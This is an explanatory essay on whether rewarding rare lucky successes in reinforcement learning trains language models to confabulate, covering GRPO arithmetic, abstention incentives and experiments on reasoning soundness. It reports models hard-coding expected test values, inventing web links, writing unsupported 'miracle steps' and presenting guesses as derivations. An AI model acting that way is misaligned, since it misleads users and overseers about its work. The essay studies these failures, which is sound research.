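# Does rewarding rare successes on tasks beyond a model's reach train confabulation?

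## The question, the training methods and the origin of the worry

Developers first train large language models to predict text, and later set them tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. This later stage, called reinforcement learning, has become a leading way to improve models at mathematics and programming. The model usually fails many of these tasks. When it does succeed at one of them, it may have found a good solution, or it may have reached the right answer by luck with bad reasoning, and a reward that depends only on the answer treats both the same.

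One competition problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an attempt at it by a small Qwen model. The model tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, and reaches a contradiction each time. It then writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checks the equation only for n = 1, and declares the pair a solution for every n. To rule out other pairs, it miscalculates f(f(n)) as n² instead of n and concludes from the mismatch that no others exist. The final answer is correct, so a program that compares only final answers gives the attempt full marks.

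Suppose the model had made 64 attempts and the other 63 had ended in a wrong answer. Training would have only this attempt to reinforce, which consists of an unexplained answer, a check of one case and a false calculation. Such cases do occur. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that the model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but with faulty reasoning behind every correct answer. They picked the questions for this property, so the set doesn't show how common such questions are. They also suspect that the model had partly memorized some answers from its earlier training, which would make the sudden jump to an answer more a recollection than a guess.

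A task's pass rate is the share of a model's independent attempts that earn the reward, and a task is beyond the model's reach when its pass rate is near zero. A rewarded attempt is a sound success if its reasoning supports its answer. Otherwise it is a lucky success, which many papers call a false positive. The worry is that rewarding lucky successes trains a model to confabulate, which means presenting an invented justification, source or action as real.

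### The training methods

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. In a reinforcement learning update, the model writes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each finished attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so the update doesn't distinguish the steps that produced a correct answer from the other steps in the attempt. If an attempt contains nine bad steps but ends with a correct answer, the update makes the bad steps more probable too.

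*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Until then, developers had mostly scored a model's attempts with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human ratings. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer matches the key or whether a text follows a checkable instruction. The score does not depend on how fluent the writing is or on the reasoning text, the steps that the model writes before its answer.

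*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the algorithm that much of RLVR now uses, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at one question, 64 of them in the original work, and each attempt receives a weight called its advantage:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

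Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Under an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same weight, called its advantage. The DeepSeek team also tried a process reward, in which a second model scores each reasoning step and a token's weight depends on the scores from its own step onward. If every attempt in a group fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from that question. If an attempt succeeds, it gets more weight the rarer success is in the group.

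An older and simpler method trains a model on its own explanations. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) show a model a few worked examples and have it write an explanation and an answer for each question in a dataset. They discard the explanations that end in a wrong answer, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and repeat with the improved model until its performance levels off. For the questions the model failed, they show it the correct answer and ask for an explanation that leads there, which they call rationalization. One prompt asks where grapes go just before checkout, with "grocery cart" already marked as correct. They leave the hint out of the training data, so the model learns to write the explanation as though it had found the answer unaided. Zelikman and colleagues say they assume that explanations leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones.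 They also show that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a right answer and zero otherwise, so it too fails to distinguish lucky successes from sound ones. Rationalization also trains the model to justify an answer it was given in advance.

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a problem that lies mostly in the future. People will have to supervise models whose work they cannot evaluate, such as a million lines of intricate code. As a stand-in, they fine-tune a small model on true labels and use it to label new examples, errors included. They then train a much larger model on those labels and compare it with a copy trained on true ones. The large model may copy the supervisor's errors, or it may draw on what it learned earlier and do better than the labels.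 In this setting, a wrong answer counts as correct whenever it matches the supervisor's mistake, so it does not depend on luck.

### Confabulation, error and lying

An ordinary error is a slip in work the model really did, such as a dropped carry in a long addition. A lie is a statement the model makes while representing it as false. Burns and colleagues similarly distinguish honesty, reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, reporting what is true. Confabulation requires presenting an invention as real, whether or not the model represents it as false.

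That openness is useful because the inner question is hard to settle. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares a confabulating model to a student who hasn't studied and cites a historian called John Smith in an essay. Over enough exams, absurd guesses occasionally earn marks that a blank page never would. Alexander first meant to call such outputs lies, because features related to deception are active inside models while they produce them. He settled on "guesses" because the model has no better answer to hold back.

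GRPO lowers the probability of any attempt that scores below its group's average, so Alexander's further claim that training does not punish wrong guesses is not quite right for this method. But under a plain outcome reward, an attempt that ends in "I could not solve this" also scores zero. It loses exactly as much probability as a wrong guess would and, unlike a guess, has no chance of being rewarded.

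These categories are hard to tell apart from the output alone. The false n² in the competition problem may be a slip, or the model may have invented it to fill in a step before the conclusion. A lucky success can also contain no invention. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a geometry problem that called for reasoning about parallel lines and an angle of 130 degrees. The model wrote only the number 40, and the checker rewarded it. This reinforces skipping the reasoning, which is a different fault from faking it.

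So "does it train confabulation?" is too blunt a question to put to an experiment. It contains four claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Training on tasks beyond reach raises the share of lucky successes among a model's right answers.
2. The reasoning text stops driving the answer: the model gets there by some other route and writes steps to fit.
3. The model abstains less, meaning that it less often declines to answer or admits that it could not do the task, and it becomes overconfident, stating more confidence than its accuracy warrants.
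4. The model gives false reports of its own work, for example that it ran a program or consulted a source when it did neither.

A model might never abstain and still write a flawless proof whenever it gets the answer right, or it might guess and admit to guessing. Researchers have also studied some of the claims separately, and not always on hard tasks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists reduced abstention and miscalibration among the side effects of RLVR in general. Such evidence supports the claim about confidence but does not show that rare successes are the cause.

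*o1 is a bad idea* (2024), by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, is an early statement of the claim about reasoning text. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Demski argues that when a user merely asks an older model to think step by step, the visible steps are in some weak sense how it arrives at the answer, because no training has pushed it to use them in any other way. Reinforcement learning rewards any pattern of text that improves the answers, whether it is better reasoning or phrases that steer the model for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Some readers replied that models that reason aloud could be safer than the alternatives if developers find ways to keep the text faithful, and Demski agreed that this was worth pursuing. In the mechanism Demski describes, the text affects the answer in a way readers can't see, while in a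 lucky success it may not affect the answer at all. In both cases, the text is of little help to a reader who wants to check the work.

### How the worry arose

The suspicion that rewards teach models to make things up appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, soon after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The model had given users web links that did not exist, and its reasoning text included a plan to format plausible ones. In a discussion with Demski, Sahil suggested that this happened because part of o1's training data came from other models and contained invented links, and another model judged the answers by how good they looked. The judging model would have had no internet access to check the links and would not have seen the reasoning text. If no other part of the reward penalised invention, training would favour plausible answers over correct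 ones.

The hypothesis implies that o1 should do the same wherever its judge could not tell good answers from ones that only looked good, for instance by putting false but plausible steps into advanced mathematics. One piece of weak support was that o1 produced a "proof" of a statement and then a "proof" of its opposite when asked for each. An objection was that o1 may have taken the links to be real. The website in one example exists, and a related model treated the address as genuine when asked about it.

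Sahil's version requires a fallible judge. If the judge had a browser to check links, invented ones would no longer be rewarded. In the competition problem, the answer key is right and the comparison is exact, but the bad reasoning is still rewarded. The question therefore also covers a checker that is always right about the answer but doesn't check the reasoning. The effect should be stronger with a flawed judge, which may reward the same invention every time, so that a model can learn it as a reliable method. A perfect answer-checker rewards a bluff only when it happens to produce the right answer, and GRPO makes the many unsuccessful bluffs less likely.

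Later arguments focused on the difficulty of the tasks rather than on the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly, typically after several failed attempts at a general solution. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn guessed that Anthropic had given it tasks that were too hard and had not guarded properly against hard-coded answers. On this account, hard tasks lead to this behavior only if the tests also accept hard-coded answers.

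*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (1a3orn, July 2026) goes further. It describes a model in training that has tried every legitimate approach it can find to a programming task. The model could report that it is stuck, but the training environment has no user to receive the report, so reporting never earns a reward. Only continued attempts can earn one, so over many rounds the model learns never to stop. Adding a few tasks that reward giving up may not fix this. If those tasks are all short, such as a request to edit a file that does not exist, the model can learn to give up early in a task but never late. On this argument, the problem can arise even when the checker grades answers correctly, because abstaining earns no reward.

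1a3orn adds a mechanism that would operate even with a perfect checker. When a model struggles for a long time and finally succeeds by fair means, the update reinforces the whole attempt, including any inclination to cut corners that was active along the way. As evidence, 1a3orn cites an experiment in which researchers encouraged a model to game tests, filtered every gamed solution out of the resulting data, and still obtained a model that gamed tests far more often than before. 1a3orn calls all of this speculative and has no direct evidence about how companies simulate users in training. A commenter objected that an intelligent agent should try unusual things when normal means fail, so the problem is which things the model will try. 1a3orn conceded being less sure of the part about desperation than of the part about missing users.

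Perfect checkers are also rarer than the name RLVR suggests. 1a3orn reports that Epoch AI, a research group, found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, its own carefully reviewed mathematics benchmark. If a developer trained a model on a problem with a wrong answer key, a correct solution would get no reward.

### Why developers choose tasks that models mostly fail

By August 2026 the argument on LessWrong had become a proposal to train on tasks with higher pass rates, around one success in four attempts. Developers have reasons to resist this proposal. Under GRPO, a model learns as little from tasks it always solves as from tasks it never solves, so useful tasks must lie in between, and there is evidence that new abilities come from the harder part of that range.

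Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran the cleanest test. They trained a very small model from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten operations, then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. They measured how often the model solved a problem at least once in 128 attempts, counting an attempt only if both the reasoning steps and the answer were right. On problems of familiar length, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but did not enable it to solve any problem that the original model could not solve in 128 attempts. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just past the familiar range, consistently improved the model's ability to solve longer problems. Problems of 17 to 20 operations, where the original model scored near zero, were too hard to give the same benefit.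 Zhang and colleagues call the range where training helps the edge of competence, and they advise developers to pick tasks that the model fails on one attempt but solves when given more attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites the result as a reason to teach missing skills before reinforcement learning starts.

Because the measure excluded lucky successes, the gains cannot be due to luck. Training on difficult tasks can produce sound reasoning, at least in a toy setting where the model already has the component skills. The result does not support 1a3orn's gloss on this literature, that the ideal task is one the model fails "almost all of the time". A task that a model fails on one try but solves within 64 could have a pass rate of 2% or of 40%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* points to the upper part of that range. In its experiments with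 groups of eight attempts, problems that the model sometimes solved gave the largest gains, and training without the problems it had failed all eight times worked better than training on the full set.

Tasks have to be sorted this way repeatedly, because problems that were once out of reach become solvable as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest retesting the pool periodically. A developer who wants those problems available once the model can solve them has a reason to keep them in the pool, but until then any rewards they yield will be rare.

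## What theory predicts

Take a task with one right answer and a checker that compares only answers. Let s be the chance that an attempt reasons soundly, and assume that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer. Let g be the chance that an unsound attempt reaches it anyway. A share s of all attempts then earns the reward soundly, and a share (1 − s)g earns it by luck. The pass rate is the sum of the two, and the share of rewarded attempts that are sound is

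sound share = s ÷ (s + (1 − s)g)

Suppose g is 1%. If the model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts (s = 30%), about 98% of its rewarded attempts are sound. That share falls to 50% at s = 1% and to 9% at s = 0.1%. This supports one premise of the worry, that lucky successes make up more of the rewarded attempts as a task moves out of reach.

How soon this happens depends on g. The share drops to about one half where s equals g, so even a very hard task yields mostly sound successes if guessing succeeds even less often. A blind guess at a whole number between 0 and 999 is right once in a thousand tries, though a model that can predict which numbers are more likely to be answers will do better. A program that must pass many tests is even harder to guess, unless the tests accept hard-coded answers. On four-option questions g is 25%, and rationalization, which shows the model the answer first,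 pushes g toward 100%.

The pass rate alone is therefore weak evidence of soundness. Under the LessWrong proposal to train at about one success in four attempts, 97% of successes would be sound if g is 1%. On four-option questions, blind guessing also gives a 25% pass rate, so possibly none of the successes would be sound.

### The weight of a lone success

GRPO gives a rare success extra weight, and the amount follows from the formula for the advantage. If one attempt in a group of G succeeds, the average reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The successful attempt's advantage is

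(1 − 1/G) ÷ (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

In a group of size G with k successes, each success gets a weight of √((G − k)/k). A single success in a group of 64 therefore gets a weight of about 7.9. If half the group succeeds, each success gets a weight of 1.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantage of a success is then 1 minus the group's success rate, so it never exceeds 1.

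| Successes among 64 attempts | Weight of each success in GRPO | Weight of each failure in GRPO | Weight of each success without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | −0.13 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 2.6 | −0.38 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The lone success has a weight of 7.9, but its group has less influence overall than a group from an easier task with 32 successes. Those successes have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 32, about four times as much. Without the division the gap is wider, 16 against 0.98. The single lucky text still gets more weight than any single text from the easier task, about eight times as much with the division and twice as much without it.

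Most groups of attempts at a task beyond a model's reach contain no success and so give no training signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the chance of an uninformative group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate and G is the number of attempts. With 64 attempts, the chance is 53% at a pass rate of 1% and 94% at 0.1%. The paper also tested small Qwen models on DAPO-MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on 83% of the problems, and one with 7 billion earned none on 79%. After one epoch of GRPO training, both figures were still about 78%. On such problems, a rare success is the only attempt the reward can reinforce.

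### Why luck cancels on average

A heavy weight on lucky texts does not by itself make bad reasoning more common. Consider any feature of the text, such as an appeal to an invented lemma. Let f be the share of attempts that have it, a their success rate, and b the success rate of attempts without it. The group's average reward is fa + (1 − f)b. Attempts with the feature beat that average by (1 − f)(a − b), and attempts without it fall short by f(a − b). If an update raises each text's probability in proportion to its advantage, the feature's share changes in proportion to

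f(1 − f)(a − b) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. What counts is a − b, how much more often attempts with the feature succeed than attempts without it.

Suppose g is 1% on a hopeless task, and 900 of 1,000 attempts invoke the invented lemma. About nine of the ten or so lucky successes will contain it, but so will about 891 of the 990 failures. The many small negative weights on those failures offset the few large positive weights on those successes. Because the lemma made no difference to the chance of success, its share does not change on average, whatever the group size. Someone reading only the rewarded attempts would wrongly conclude that training was teaching the model to invent lemmas.

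Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general version. They define a trait as any measurable property of a model's output. An update multiplies each output's probability by some factor, and they show that the trait's average changes by the covariance between the trait and that factor. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. A trait can spread without causing success, as long as it accompanies success. The equation accounts for a change between two checkpoints but doesn't forecast a whole training run.

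Their experiment with hints tests almost directly whether luck cancels. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion from "another person", and rewarded only correct answers. In different runs the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They measured whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. When suggestions were right 25% of the time, no better than chance, the effect was close to zero at the end of training. When suggestions were right more often, some runs ended with a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion. This happened in one run in three at 50%, and in two in three at both 75% and 90%.

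The model could learn to solve these questions, reaching 99% accuracy without suggestions. In several runs, it still came to rely on the shortcut. On a task beyond its reach, the model would be less able to learn a real solution in place of a shortcut that beats chance.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) has a related result on habits that are merely common. A model plays games in which a familiar key usually opens a chest. Although the model used that key in most of the rewarded games, training moved its decisions toward the better choice when habit and evidence conflicted. This happened in all six combinations of training objective and group size.

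Abstention has no such protection, because it never earns the reward. The difference a − b therefore favors answering whenever g is above zero, even if the model has no chance of a sound solution. On such a task the raw difference is small, 0.01 when g is 1%. But GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is only about 0.1 when nearly every attempt answers. The pressure against abstaining becomes about 0.1, ten times the raw difference.

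A checker that compares only final answers gives the same score to an attempt that reaches 40 through a false proof and one that says "I am guessing" and answers 40. Training favors the false proof over the admission only under one of two conditions. The grader may read the text and prefer the proof, as in Sahil's account of o1's invented links. Or attempts with false proofs may reach the right answer more often for some other reason. For example, a model that sets out to write a proof might work longer and rule out a few wrong answers, even if the proof fails. Training would then strengthen both the extra work and the pretense of a proof.

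### What the average hides

Averages describe what happens over very many successes, but a task beyond the model's reach produces few. A phrase that appears in half of all attempts and has no effect on success will usually appear in 45 to 55 of 100 lone successes, so the updates that strengthen it and those that weaken it nearly cancel. With only four successes, it has a one in sixteen chance of appearing in all of them. Out of a thousand independent features of this kind, about sixty would appear in all four, and training on those successes would strengthen all sixty even though none of them helped. Population geneticists call the same process drift, and it is strongest in small populations.

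GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards makes drift worse on hard tasks. In any group with both successes and failures, the squared advantages add up to the group size, G. In a group of 64, one success therefore disturbs the model about as much as 32 successes would, although the update depends on a single event. Without the division, the sum is about 1 for one success and 16 for 32. Leaving it out thus reduces the noise from rare successes, but also reduces anything useful the model could learn from them.

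The weight also applies to the whole text, so if a lone success contains both a good idea and a false claim to have checked the result, training reinforces both. With repeated sampling, training would eventually distinguish the idea from the claim, provided some successful attempts contain one without the other. With only a handful of successes, that may never happen.

1a3orn argues that a long struggle ending in honest success reinforces an inclination to cut corners. According to the formula, this happens only if attempts with that inclination succeed more often than attempts at the same task without it. That is plausible where persistence helps and the inclination comes with persistence, but it isn't guaranteed, because the failed attempts were presumably just as desperate.

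Internal states can spread in this way too. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters while GRPO trained it on school mathematics. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, those that correlated with wrong answers generally became less active, and unrelated ones stayed near their starting level, although the reward did not directly depend on any of them. None of the features had a label such as "desperation", so the result supports the mechanism but not 1a3orn's particular example.

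Small samples have another effect. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update but misses a rare kind of correct solution entirely. If the rare kind has probability τ and the pass rate is p, the chance is

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

They were thinking of unusual correct solutions, but the formula also fits sound solutions to a task beyond the model's reach. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being sound (s) and a 1% chance of succeeding by luck (g), a group of 64 attempts contains a success about 51% of the time and only lucky successes about 44% of the time. Nearly nine in ten updates from such a task therefore involve no sound attempt.

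Because probabilities sum to one, an update that makes the sampled successes more likely can also make unsampled correct solutions less likely. Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct output rose at every group size. At intermediate sizes, however, that probability concentrated on a small share of the correct outputs, and most of the other correct outputs became less likely.

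The proposed remedy is to scale down the updates from groups with many successes. In its simplest setting, the update from a group of eight attempts keeps seven eighths of its weight when one attempt succeeds, but only half when four do. This protects rare solutions if the rare successes are sound. On tasks where rare successes are mostly luck, it would give those lucky successes relatively more weight in training.

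### A theorem in favor of outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, apply this kind of arithmetic to soundness itself and reach an optimistic conclusion. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does, which is g under another name. They assume that α is greater than β, because a model trained on a great deal of text has learned to draw conclusions that fit its reasoning. They also assume that the group contains both successes and failures, and that it is large enough for its average and standard deviation to settle near their true values. The expected advantages are then

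correct reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β) ÷ σ

incorrect reasoning: −s(α − β) ÷ σ

The upper one is positive and the lower one is negative, so GRPO should make correct reasoning steadily more common, even though the checker does not evaluate the reasoning.

The negative figure is an average over all unsound attempts, most of which fail. Training still rewards a lucky success as much as a sound one. With s at 0.1%, g at 1% and α at 100%, both get about +9.5 in a large group, while unsound attempts average about −0.01. Training favors sound reasoning only because reasoning that got lucky once will usually fail the next time.

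The assumption of a gap between α and β mostly holds as s approaches zero, because sound reasoning becomes rarer on a harder task but no less reliable when it occurs. The gap can close or reverse if the answer key is wrong or if some unsound method works dependably. In the later conference version, Wen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that biases and false beliefs from earlier training may violate the assumption, and that GRPO could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

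Even where the assumption holds, β is an average over every kind of unsound attempt. Suppose 0.1% of attempts are sound, 2% use a shortcut that works half the time, and the rest always fail. Unsound attempts as a whole succeed about 1% of the time, so α is far above β and the theorem applies. But the shortcut also succeeds more often than the group's average. It starts out twenty times as common as sound reasoning, so the average update adds about ten times as much probability to it. Sound reasoning has the higher success rate and would overtake the shortcut in an endless run with unlimited samples, but a real run may stop long before that.

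On tasks beyond a model's reach, the counts from DAPO-MATH suggest that most groups don't meet the requirement of being mixed. The requirement of a large group is the hardest to meet. The theorem's prediction of steady improvement depends on it, though the signs of the two advantages don't, since a success always scores above a failure in the same group. At s = 0.1%, a group of 64 contains a sound attempt about 6% of the time, and a developer would need 10,000 attempts to expect ten sound ones. In practice, the steady rise that the theorem describes would look like long stretches of drift with an occasional push in the right direction.

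In the games with the chest where switching away from the key was seldom rewarded, training strengthened the model's existing habit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* describes the outcome as worse than no training.

When the same question comes up repeatedly, the model can also memorise its answer. Unlike the invented lemma, the final answer determines success. If the correct answer is 40, attempts that end in 40 always succeed and all others fail, so no feature has a larger a − b. Training can therefore make the model more likely to write 40 after almost any reasoning, which raises g in the soundness ratio for that question. If g reaches 50% while s stays at 30%, the sound share falls from 98% to 46%. Once every attempt gives the right answer, the group is uninformative and the reward can no longer improve the reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that flawed reasoning persisted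 on questions that their model had learned to answer correctly almost every time.

Memorizing an answer helps only with the question it answers. The theorem covers one question at a time and, as its proponents say, guarantees nothing about how the model will reason on others.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Scoring can discourage abstention even when samples are large and the checker is accurate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) observe that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has confidence c in its best answer, giving that answer earns c points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A model that maximizes its score therefore never abstains, however small c is. Their argument concerns published benchmarks, which developers compete on, but an outcome reward in training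 has the same structure.

They propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. With a penalty of L, an answer is worth

c − (1 − c)L

The expected score for answering is negative when c is below L ÷ (1 + L). To make abstention the better choice below a confidence of t, the grader sets L = t ÷ (1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

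For tasks beyond a model's reach, a tiny penalty for wrong answers is enough to make abstaining the better choice. If an answer has a 1% chance of being right, the penalty only has to exceed about 0.01 points.

Such a penalty needs care in GRPO, again because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight abstains, each of the other seven has a 10% chance of being right, and the penalty is 0.01. An answer scores about 0.09 on average and an abstention scores zero, so the model should answer. But in 48% of such groups, all seven answers are wrong. The scores are then one zero and seven values of −0.01, and dividing by their small standard deviation gives the abstention an advantage of 2.6. In the other groups, its advantage is usually between −0.6 and 0. Its average advantage over all groups is about 1, so training would push the model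 to abstain even though the scoring rule favors answering. Without the division, training would push the model to answer.

A penalty for wrong answers also doesn't assess the model's reasoning. It changes when the model should answer, but a lucky correct answer with a false proof still gets full marks. Some developers also score the model's stated confidence, which addresses overconfidence but doesn't check the proof either.

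### When a habit spreads to other tasks

The arithmetic so far is for each task separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit that training strengthens on one task may therefore appear on another where it has never been rewarded. Only experiments can show how much this happens, but there is now some theory about which habits should transfer between tasks.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers had mostly argued about these pressures in words. The framework predicts that if a developer spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more kinds of training environment, strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward itself,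 will gain on strategies that work in only one.

This is largely because a habit that helps in every environment is reinforced more often than a trick that works in only one. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, ten updates reinforce the trick and all 1,000 reinforce the habit. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can similarly start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the environments must be.

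Neither work is about confabulation, but the same counting argument applies to it. Giving an answer rather than abstaining earns at least a little reward in every environment where abstention earns nothing, so it should spread widely, whereas a memorized answer should not because it earns reward on only one question.

On tasks that the model can partly solve, attempts written as derivations succeed much more often than admitted guesses, because they include the sound attempts. Training should therefore strengthen the derivation form on those tasks. If the form then carries over to hopeless tasks, the model will present its guesses there as derivations. An outcome reward on those tasks won't correct this, because a false proof and an admitted guess score the same. On this account, hopeless tasks add drift and discourage abstention, but the habit of presenting guesses as derivations comes mainly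 from tasks within reach, so a model could still learn it even if the developer dropped every hopeless task from training.

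## Experiments on reasoning quality under outcome rewards

In theory, outcome rewards favor sound reasoning if the model samples enough of it. Otherwise, shortcuts and drift determine the result. Finding out which happens in practice requires reading the reasoning behind correct answers before and after training.

### Lucky successes in an outcome-trained model

Mang and colleagues read the reasoning most closely, though only after training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 9,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps with an outcome reward. Instead of GRPO, they used PPO, an older, related algorithm that compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the reward rather than a group average. They then sampled four attempts at each of 170 benchmark problems. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics sorted the lucky successes into six kinds.

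| Kind of lucky success | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero, which happens to hold | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused steps that don't lead there | 21 |
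| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Most of these are slips or gaps in rigor. The best candidates for confabulation are the miracle steps, where the model presents an answer as the result of work that didn't produce it, and the overgeneralizations, where it claims a proof it never gave. Together they make up about a third of the total.

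The annotators also labeled attempts by a second model, trained with a different reward. Across both models, they judged 14% of right answers to be lucky on MATH-500, the easiest of the four benchmarks, and between 41% and 53% on the other three. That fits the premise that more successes are due to luck on harder problems, though the benchmarks also differ in the kinds of answer they require.

The pattern is stronger on problems that the model gets right only after many attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the outcome-trained model gave at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts on about 58% of the problems, but it gave a solution that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged sound on only 26.7%. So for more than half of the problems it answered correctly, none of its solutions were judged sound.

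To find where the miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with a miracle step and 63% of problems with other kinds of lucky success. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that this link between miracle steps and memorized answers is only a correlation. Whatever the cause, an unsound attempt can succeed far more often than a random guess would.

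Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 one attempt at each of the 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly by luck. Lucky successes made up 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The figure for o4-mini may be too high, because it tends to leave out steps. On one geometry problem, all four models overlooked that four points on a line could come in a different order, which is a careless mistake rather than a fabrication.

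### Rewarding the reasoning instead

The second model was trained the same way, except that its reward was a rubric score instead of the outcome reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, and a small model learned to score attempts as Gemini would. The score gave partial credit, so the second model could learn from a problem even if no attempt reached the right answer.

By Gemini's count, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more opportunities for error. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

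The fall in miracle steps probably overstates the improvement. The count leaves out attempts to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, and the rubric-trained model was trained to earn high rubric scores. The annotators' labels, which the paper uses only to test Gemini as a judge, show a smaller difference. The annotators marked 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 right answers as lucky (38%), and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). The rubric-trained model had more right answers, possibly on harder problems, so this comparison may understate its progress. About 18% of the attempts to which the rubric scorer gave full marks were still lucky.

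Neither set of figures shows that the outcome reward raised the rate of unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues compare the outcome reward with a rubric but don't report the model's rate before training. The outcome reward may have made unsound reasoning more common, or reduced it by less than the rubric did.

### Soundness before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured reasoning quality from the start of training. They reproduced DAPO, a published GRPO-style recipe, on Qwen2.5-32B with about 17,000 mathematics problems, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model check the reasoning in each attempt three times. Among attempts with right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward. After 400 steps, the model answered some questions correctly almost every time, but on the median such question only about 70% of the right answers had sound reasoning.

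Soundness also rose on questions that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. This is the closest thing to direct evidence on tasks beyond a model's reach, and it counts against the worry. But the run mixed these questions with easier ones, and training on the easier ones may have caused the improvement. There is also no baseline, because the original model never answered the hard questions correctly. The later averages cover only questions that the model had begun to answer correctly, many of which may no longer have been beyond its reach.

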